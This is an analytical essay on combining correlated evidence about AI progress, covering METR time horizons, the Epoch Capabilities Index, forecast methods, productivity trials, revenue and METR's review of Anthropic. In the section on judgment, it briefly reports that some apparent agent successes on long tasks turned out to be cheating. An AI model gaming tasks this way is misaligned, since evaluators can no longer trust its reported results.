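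Another reply is that many decisions don't require a precise number. Gutierrez and colleagues note that a doctor or policymaker sometimes needs to know only whether something helps or harms. This was nearly the case for HDL, since a company deciding whether to develop a drug mainly wanted to know whether raising HDL would prevent heart attacks. But knowing the direction of an effect isn't enough when the decision depends on its size.

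The most direct reply is to supply the missing weights. Shapland, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative approach to evidence triangulation*, first define the target question and relate each study's own question to it. They then judge the direction and size of each study's biases, and combine the results in a meta-analysis that adjusts for them. A simple version of such an adjustment looks like this:

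$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j w_j(\hat\theta_j - \mu_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{s_j^2 + v_j^2}$$

The analyst subtracts $\mu_j$, the expected bias of study $j$, from the study's result, then weights the result according to the study's standard error, $s_j$, and the analyst's uncertainty about the bias, $v_j$. In an ordinary meta-analysis, a study with a million participants has a tiny $s_j$ and can outweigh all the others. With this method, its weight cannot exceed $1/v_j^2$, however many people it includes.

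Shapland and colleagues tried their framework on the question of whether beta-carotene, a nutrient found in carrots, affects the risk of coronary heart disease. Thirteen observational studies suggested that a high intake reduces the risk, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.76 to 0.91). Five trials gave 1.00 (0.98 to 1.01), and one genetic study gave 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07). After the adjustments, all three designs showed little evidence of any effect, and the combined relative risk was 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02).

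The combined figure is a weak test of the framework, because the trials are so precise that they dominate it. A precision-weighted average of the three unadjusted results is also 1.00. More interestingly, the observational studies agreed with the trials once the analysts had allowed for the studies' biases. But for beta-carotene, the trials had already shown what the answer should be. The framework would be most valuable where no such trials exist, and there the combined estimate would depend much more on the analysts' judgements about bias.

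Data can inform some of those judgements. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* cites a study of 228 meta-analyses, which found that problems with randomisation and blinding exaggerate a trial's effect by about 10% on average. An analyst can use that figure for a new trial with the same problems. Similar figures are harder to get for observational studies because their confounding differs from one question to the next. The analyst can still vary $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ over a plausible range to see whether the conclusion changes, which at least shows other people which judgement they would have to dispute.

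An analyst who decides what biases to assume after seeing the results can make almost any two methods agree. In qualitative triangulation, a researcher might similarly try several negative controls and report only the one that fits. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest registering the protocol before the analysis, though they note that nobody has properly evaluated how well this works for triangulation. Wolters recommends involving more or less independent researchers in different parts of a project, since a team that carries out all the methods may selectively report results that agree.

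## How much independence agreement requires

Different methods rarely have completely unrelated errors. Two teams of epidemiologists may rely on the same hospital records, and two AI benchmarks may both use tasks that a program can score. Agreement between such methods still provides some evidence, and a simple formula can roughly estimate how much.

### Counting correlated estimates

Suppose $n$ estimates of the same quantity are equally precise, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two of the errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

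$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of $k$ fully independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Estimates | $r=0$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
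| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

Five series are worth about 2.8 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only about 1.3 if the correlation is 0.7. Adding more series can't raise the effective number above $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. This is because a fraction $r$ of each series' error variance comes from error they all share, which averaging doesn't reduce.

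One unrelated source can add more information than many related ones. Three series with an $r$ of 0.7 count as 1.25 sources. A fourth of the same kind adds 0.04, while one with unrelated errors adds 1. Even if the unrelated series had four times the error variance, it would add 0.25, provided the analyst gives imprecise sources less weight. Rough evidence on AI progress can therefore be useful to a forecaster who already has METR's much more careful series.

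Finding $r$ is difficult. Costa's concentration index doesn't measure it, and nobody can calculate it from the estimates without knowing the true value. A forecaster has to judge it from how people made the estimates.

### Two sources and a possible shared fault

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion for yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Suppose a sound source finds a speed-up with probability $s$ if there was one, and with probability $f$ if there wasn't. There is also a chance $c$ of a fault that makes both sources find a speed-up whatever the truth. If both do find one, the odds that progress really sped up are multiplied by

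$$\frac{c+(1-c)s^2}{c+(1-c)f^2}$$

With $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$ and even odds at the start, the probability that progress really sped up becomes:

| Chance of a fault | After one source | After two with a shared fault | After two with separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 30% | 66% | 70% | 79% |

In the last column, faults in the two sources occur independently. If the chance of a fault is 30%, a second source raises the probability from 66% to 79% when the faults are independent, but only to 70% when the fault is shared. Unreliable sources can still support one another if they tend to fail for different reasons.

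Adding more sources that agree can weaken the case for a claim. If there is a 10% chance that the sources share a fault, agreement among three multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 5.2, but agreement among ten multiplies them by only 2. Ten sound sources that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about one time in ten, so complete agreement among them starts to suggest a shared fault.

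### Correlated scores and correlated errors

The $r$ in the formula is a correlation between errors, which is easy to confuse with a correlation between scores. Let the score of system $i$ on benchmark $k$ be

$$x_{ik} = T_i + B_i + e_{ik}$$

Here $T_i$ is the system's true ability and $e_{ik}$ is the benchmark's own error. The term $B_i$ is an error common to all the benchmarks, perhaps because the developer trained the system on that sort of test. If these parts are unrelated and have variances $V_T$, $V_e$ and $V_B$, the correlation between the scores on two benchmarks is

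$$\frac{V_T+V_B}{V_T+V_B+V_e}$$

True ability and shared error raise the correlation between benchmark scores in exactly the same way. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.9 and $V_e$, the variance of each benchmark's independent error, is 1. The scores alone can't show whether the benchmarks mostly track ability, with $V_T = 8$ and $V_B = 1$, or mostly share an error, with $V_T = 2$ and $V_B = 7$. The correlation between their errors, $V_B/(V_B+V_e)$, is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.88 in the second.

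Scores on real benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This may be because models have a general ability that helps with every kind of task, or because developers are improving them on the same kinds of test at the same time. Putting 0.73 into the formula would treat real differences in ability as shared error, and so wrongly reduce 38 benchmarks to the equivalent of only 1.4 sources.

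Part of the correlation comes from the models' ages. As Epoch AI points out, models separated by years differ on almost any task. METR's series, for example, runs from GPT-2 to recent systems. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are perfectly correlated between generations of models, but have a correlation of only 0.3 within a generation. If the variance between generations is ten times the variance within them, the overall correlation is 0.94.

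The correlation between two series also doesn't measure how fast they are growing, which is a problem for forecasting. If training on similar tasks exaggerated the growth of both series by half, their correlation could stay the same even though both growth rates were wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a check

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) seems a natural check on METR's series, because it combines dozens of benchmarks from many different makers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and fitted

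$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

In this equation, $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so they can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

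The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results to score a model. The method uses neither release dates nor the time that tasks take people, so it does not force the index to rise steadily or to match METR's horizons.

Even so, the two series match well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had also measured. On the remaining models, the line explained about 85% of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.85). The 18 individual benchmarks that shared enough models with METR had a median $R^2$ of 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though it tests coding, which is close to METR's own subject.

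The index's success in predicting METR's horizons is some evidence that METR's series reflects broad progress, not just progress on one kind of coding task. But the models span several years, so release dates alone would also predict horizons well. The index and METR's series may also be less independent now. METR's horizons were not among the original 38 benchmarks, but Epoch AI later described all the benchmarks in its correlation analysis as inputs to the index, and that analysis appears to include METR's. If METR's series is now an input, any new correlation between the two is partly a result of that overlap.

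The growth rates seem to match even better, but this match is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on a conversion rate that came from comparing the ECI with METR's horizons. Epoch AI estimates from September 2026 data that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out. Epoch AI also says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, the same as METR's doubling time since 2023 on its second suite.

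The change in speed is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on the units. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The growth of METR's horizons also sped up, but by 40% and from October 2024. The two series therefore agree that progress sped up, but agree less on how much. Such breaks are also easy to find by accident. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data with no acceleration, and it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

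Training on similar tasks could have sped up both series without an equal gain in other kinds of work. Many of the index's benchmarks, like METR's suite, consist of problems that a program can score, and developers turned to reinforcement learning on such problems at about the time both series accelerated. The two series could therefore agree even if both exaggerate the general speed-up. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models.

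The benchmarks were also changing, and more than half of those that Ho and colleagues used came out in 2024 or 2025. To put old and new benchmarks on one scale, the method assumes that scores on each follow a logistic curve, and that these curves differ only in position and steepness. If that assumption is slightly wrong, an error in linking old and new benchmarks could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

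A measure that developers haven't trained for would help separate these explanations. Epoch AI looked at one candidate, WeirdML V2, on which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It found no acceleration, as one would expect if the speed-up were limited to the tasks that developers concentrate on. But the data covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

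The index is more useful where it disagrees with METR. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150 in Epoch AI's data, but METR's horizons for them are 214 and 320 minutes. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 8 points. At 5 points per doubling, that rise would increase the horizon from METR's 121 minutes for o3 to about 6 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours.

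METR may have overestimated that horizon, as Barry's noise correction also suggests, or Anthropic's models may be better at software than at other things. Ho and colleagues found some sign of the second explanation, since Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Both explanations matter to a forecaster, who could not have seen either from METR's series alone.

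### Three methods and one date

The AI Futures Project relied on agreement between methods when it updated its forecasts in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They extrapolated METR's time horizons, as before, and added extrapolations of coding uplift and of the leading AI company's revenue.

They published a simplified version of the uplift method, which is easy to check by hand. Let $U_0$ be the uplift now and $U^*$ the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, doubling every $D$ months. The wait is then

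$$m = D\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The calculation has the same form as the one for time horizons.

In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. Lifland and colleagues found this surprising and called it "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts", but said they were still very uncertain.

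It is reasonable to count agreement between the methods as evidence, because they have different weaknesses. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, as well as on what its AI can do. Uplift is hard to measure. If Kokotajlo's threshold for the time horizon had been wrong by a factor of a thousand, the horizon method would probably have given a date years away from the others.

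Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the resulting dates in his head. He also compared the real world with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring one in early 2028. All this made him slightly more confident. However, the comparison isn't completely independent evidence, because it includes the forecasters' own estimates of uplift.

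Agreement can test only the parts in which the methods differ, and these three share most of one model. Suppose method $k$ needs $n_k$ more doublings of its own quantity, which at present doubles every $D_k$ months. The model converts those doublings into a required level of capability and then calculates when AI will reach it. If capability grows on average at $\rho$ times its present rate, the wait is roughly

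$$m_k = \frac{n_k D_k}{\rho}$$

Each method has its own $n_k$ and $D_k$, but $\rho$ is almost the same for all three. $\rho$ depends on the projections of compute and research staff, and on how much AI speeds up its own development. If the forecasters assume that $\rho$ is 1 and it turns out to be 0.75, a 15-month wait becomes 20 months whichever method they use, and the methods still agree as closely as before.

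All three methods relied on the same calculation of how AI would speed up research, so their agreement gave no warning that the calculation might be wrong. The forecasters had reasons to doubt it. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, wrote that the projections were rough and had not changed since December, although he had come to expect more investment in AI. Lifland made his own forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The doubts were justified, since by November the group had concluded that AI was speeding up progress far more than was likely under its August model.

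The methods also share a scale of capability. The model treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, and the revenue method assumes that revenue grows exponentially with the ECI. The estimate of uplift growth uses Anthropic's own version of the index. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that uplift was doubling about every two months, but Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on that index, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses Epoch's method and adds its internal benchmarks. Errors in how that method measures the distance between models can therefore affect both the revenue and the uplift forecasts.

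Finally, each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods, and the evidence allowed a wide range of values. Kokotajlo considered evidence for a present uplift of anywhere from 1.04 to 4. With his other two estimates unchanged, the simplified method gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and autumn 2027 for an uplift of 4. Someone who already expected a particular date could easily, without noticing, choose inputs that led to it.

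Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. The exception was Lifland, who had seen the simplified uplift method's prediction before he set his own inputs for uplift.

The overall forecasts partly support this worry. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These dates span more than two years even though all three people had the same methods available, whereas one person using three methods got nearly the same date each time. The comparison isn't clean, because the medians include each person's weighting of the methods and adjustments to the model. But it suggests that the date depended more on who chose the inputs than on which quantity they extrapolated.

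Very close agreement also doesn't make the date more certain than looser agreement would. Suppose each of the three methods has errors that the others don't share, and these could move its date by about a year. Even if all three methods were unbiased, their dates would fall within three months of one another only about 2% of the time. Such close agreement could be luck, or the separate errors could be smaller than the forecasters thought, or something could have influenced all three dates.

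If shared errors make up half the variance, the three methods provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent sources. If they make up 70%, the figure is 1.25. Nobody can measure the share, but the methods rely on one model, one set of projections and one person choosing the inputs, so a share in that range is more plausible than 20%. The agreement gives Kokotajlo a good reason to worry less about his time-horizon threshold, but it is only a weak reason for other people to trust his date.

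## What other evidence on AI progress shows

Kokotajlo's three methods shared a model and a forecaster. Other evidence is less closely tied to METR's software tasks. Researchers have estimated horizons in other fields, asked maintainers to review AI-written code, run randomised trials, tracked revenue and examined one company's internal records. Many of these researchers also work at METR. This matters less than it may seem, because an error in how METR times people on its tasks can't affect a study that doesn't use those times.

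### Time horizons in other fields

In 2025, METR estimated time horizons in several fields, using existing benchmarks and the time humans take to complete their tasks. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus to change a setting, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

The gap of 40 to 100 times between computer use and software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If computer use improved at one doubling every four months, it would be about two years behind software. A forecaster who knows only that AI is bad at a kind of work therefore knows little about when it will become good at it, because the growth rate matters as much as the current level.

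Epoch AI made a similar comparison in 2025 using OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. The AI systems' 50% horizon on these tasks was therefore probably under two minutes, while METR's estimate for the best systems on software tasks was about an hour. METR's study also used OSWorld, so Epoch's result isn't independent confirmation.

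Epoch AI also describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies time horizons to chess and gives computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but even if it is right, those horizons would have been a poor basis for forecasting the automation of office work. Short office tasks can also be hard to automate. An email takes a few minutes to write, but the AI may not know what the sender and recipient agreed over lunch.

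The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI systems can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. That is slower than METR's rate since 2023 and close to METR's long-run rate. The estimate adds measurement by a second organisation, which is what METR's series most lacks, but it also covers a different field, so either change could explain the difference in growth.

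OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks their models can do inside the companies. Naam found that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer than these figures, and those in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times longer. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could do internally grew much more slowly than either forecast implied.

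The extrapolations in this comparison aren't METR measurements. Naam used values that someone had estimated from ECI scores, so an error in that conversion would change the ratios. The 80% success rate also makes the gap larger if company tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty. With the logistic curve from METR's method,

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. If success fell half as steeply with task length, the 80% horizon would be about a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon. The two kinds of work could therefore have the same 50% horizon but 80% horizons that differ fivefold. That would explain only part of Naam's gap.

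### Judgment

Progress on tasks that a program can check may not carry over to work whose quality is hard to define. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results on both kinds of task. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

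METR had seen the same division earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. For example, they could recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code, which is the task in MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. Some of the apparent successes on long tasks turned out to be cheating, so agents can look better than they are even on checkable tasks.

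A score of zero is difficult to interpret. If a model submits $n$ designs and none is useful, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 26% for 10 designs and 6% for 50. The result also depends on where METR's staff set the pass mark, and few evaluations designed by human researchers might have met it either. A pass mark can also hide progress, because a model could go from hopeless to nearly useful in a year and score zero throughout. This probably makes AI progress look slower than it is. Since these results come from one date, they can't give a growth rate. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

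*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgment and found a very different result. It gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which is about a tenfold gain over ten months. At that rate, the best model would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts when the trend began.

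Choosing experiments is a large part of what people mean by research taste, so TasteVal is evidence against the view that AI has improved only at writing code. But the two results are compatible, because in TasteVal the model can see from each experiment whether it is on the right track, while someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and may wait months to learn whether anyone finds it useful. TasteVal probably overstates AI's advantage in real research because of this quick feedback, and because the experts were working on someone else's problem through someone else's coding agent. Using the best human attempt as the standard tends to understate that advantage.

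### Code that passes its tests

When software maintainers review a proposed change, they consider whether it works, but also whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the program, and comes with documentation and tests. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of tasks from real projects. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review.

METR followed this with a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers reviewed AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark taken from their own projects. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. METR allowed for maintainers being inconsistent and also rejecting some human-written changes.

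If reviewers reject a share $d$ of the passing solutions at every task length, a system's success rate becomes $(1-d)\,p(t)$. With $\beta$ at 0.6 and $d$ at 30%, the 50% horizon falls by about two-thirds. With $d$ at 50%, there is no 50% horizon, because even a system that passed every test would satisfy the reviewers only half the time. Changing what counts as success can therefore move a horizon further than any of Barry's changes to the analysis did.

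If reviewers reject the same share of every system's code, counting only acceptable code shrinks all the time horizons by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If newer systems write cleaner code, the rejected share falls over time, and progress in acceptable code is faster than METR's trend. If developers train their models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, progress in acceptable code is slower than the trend. Reviews have covered only a few generations of agents, which is too few to show which of these is happening.

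The reviews probably exaggerate how far AI is from being useful. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change before the maintainer accepts it. A rejected solution may also take only ten minutes to fix. A company wants to know how much time its programmers save after making those fixes, and a randomised trial can measure that directly.

### Trials and surveys of productivity

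METR's first trial ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

This was a surprising result from the organisation that had published the steep graph a few months earlier. The two don't contradict each other, because the graph shows which tasks an agent can finish alone, mostly without prior context, while the developers in the trial knew their own code and had to bring the AI's work up to their projects' standards. But anyone who had read the graph as a measure of how much AI helped programmers in 2025 would have been badly wrong.

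METR then began a larger trial, which had around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by November 2025 (METR, 2025). Its February 2026 update estimated a speed-up of 1.04 times for newly recruited developers and about 1.2 times for returning ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says the true speed-up was likely larger, because some developers had refused to join or had withheld tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

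Suppose a developer has two one-hour tasks, and AI cuts one to 20 minutes and the other to 55. Together they take 75 minutes instead of 120, a speed-up of 1.6. If the developer keeps the first task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.09. As AI improves, people will withhold more tasks, so this error will grow and make the measured trend too flat.

Agents that work in parallel cause another problem. A developer who runs three agents at once might take 90 minutes to finish three tasks that would have taken an hour each if done one at a time. Output has doubled, but a study that times each task separately would record every task as taking 50% longer. METR now considers the original design unreliable and is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' logs.

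Employees of AI companies report much larger gains. A forum comment by wunan cites an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x. A later survey of Anthropic's staff found an uplift of about 4x. According to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x with internal models by November 2026.

There are good reasons to discount these figures. The developers in METR's first trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 4 times would really be 2.7, though nobody knows whether the factor applies to different people and better tools. METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the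 survey's size, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

People may also report how much AI speeds them up when the useful measure is how much value it adds. METR (2026) separated the two in a survey of AI users, defining value as what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Speed can look impressive because people do extra tasks that AI is good at but that they wouldn't have bothered with before. A METR research note on Anthropic's code output, published in July 2026, considers the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than 20-fold, but that such code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At those values, a 20-fold increase in code would amount to anything from no gain to a fourfold gain in value.

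The same note infers from the volume of code that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive. But coding is only part of research. If it once took half a researcher's time and each idea needs a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code, because the other half of the work still takes as long. A much larger increase in code means either that researchers are substituting code for other work, by testing more ideas instead of thinking longer about each, or that much of the new code is worth little. Under one set of assumptions about substitution, the note estimates a productivity uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. It also lists reasons this estimate could be too high, including AI code being more than twice as wordy as human code and researchers writing code for fun. Some people at METR disagree with the assumptions.

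The trials and surveys agree on the direction of change, but neither gives a reliable size. The trials are probably too low and the surveys too high, but that doesn't establish that the true uplift in early 2026 lies between about 1.2 and 4. Epidemiologists require that methods compared in this way address the same question, and these don't. Open-source developers with public tools may really gain much less than Anthropic's researchers do with internal models and almost unlimited computing power.

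### Revenue

Revenue doesn't depend on anyone's benchmark, and customers have a reason to judge AI by what it does for them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing.

Part of this acceleration comes from adding up companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If Anthropic starts the year with a share $s$ of the total and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows by a factor of

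$$10s + 3.5(1-s)$$

With Anthropic at a fifth of the revenue, the combined total grows 4.8-fold a year, about the figure for 2025, without either company speeding up. The 2026 figure of 8 is harder to explain this way. Todd says Anthropic did not yet have a majority of the revenue, and even a half share gives less than 7 under the formula, so at least one company had probably sped up. However, eightfold annual growth is 68% a quarter, compared with 47% at the 2025 rate, and a few months of unusually good sales could account for that difference.

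Revenue can understate or overstate capability. Todd argues that AI services are more likely to be priced below their value than above it, because open-source models compete fiercely. A company short of chips may also be unable to meet demand for its models. On the other hand, revenue can rise for years after a capability appears, as customers learn about it and reorganise their work. These problems have little to do with how METR writes or times tasks, so revenue is one of the most independent checks available. It is less independent in the type of work it covers, because much of the new revenue comes from coding agents. Revenue could therefore grow quickly while AI remained poor at judgment.

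### Inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which moved so many forecasts in November 2026, used evidence that outsiders don't normally see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's description of the material, quoted by Mowshowitz, also lists Anthropic's own analyses of the AI speed-up and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

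METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

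When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old pace. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. In a forecast, a 30-month wait at the old pace would become about 21 months at 1.4 times that pace and about 16 months at 1.9 times.

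A sudden jump can also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz says that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. A jump doesn't recur every year, so on this reading future progress would be about 14% slower than the 1.9 figure implies. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably different stages of the same training, so they would add less information than two separately trained models.

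METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, the same speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025 than they do now. It found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training models, although some researchers saw "signs of life". The rest of the argument for the 80% isn't public.

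Cotra worked out how much AI would have to help individual researchers to produce a doubling. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Let $g_C$ and $g_A$ be their contributions to the old growth rate. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution of algorithms has to increase by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_C+g_A)-g_C}{g_A} = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

For AI progress to double in speed without any extra contribution from compute, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if it contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to be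 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to roughly 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it assumes that labour has an exponent of one half. With an exponent of 0.7, algorithms improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast would require an uplift of only 3.7 to 4.8, and with an exponent of 0.3, an uplift of 21 to 39. Cotra herself calls the estimate very uncertain. The staff's impressions also aren't fully independent of METR's conclusion, because METR interviewed staff and looked at the company's own estimates of its speed-up.

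The calculation explains how large reported productivity gains can coexist with a modest speedup in overall progress. If researchers are 4 times as productive, algorithms improve twice as fast and, assuming the same shares for compute, total progress is 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. According to METR's July note, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos that its overall uplift was "well short of" 2 times, which is therefore compatible with the staff survey's figure of 4.

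Davidson (2026) instead concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. This result counts against the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model that only compute limits research, although a bottleneck could still appear later.

Because of the redactions, outsiders can see only the weaker part of the case. METR's list of what it saw but couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that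 criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

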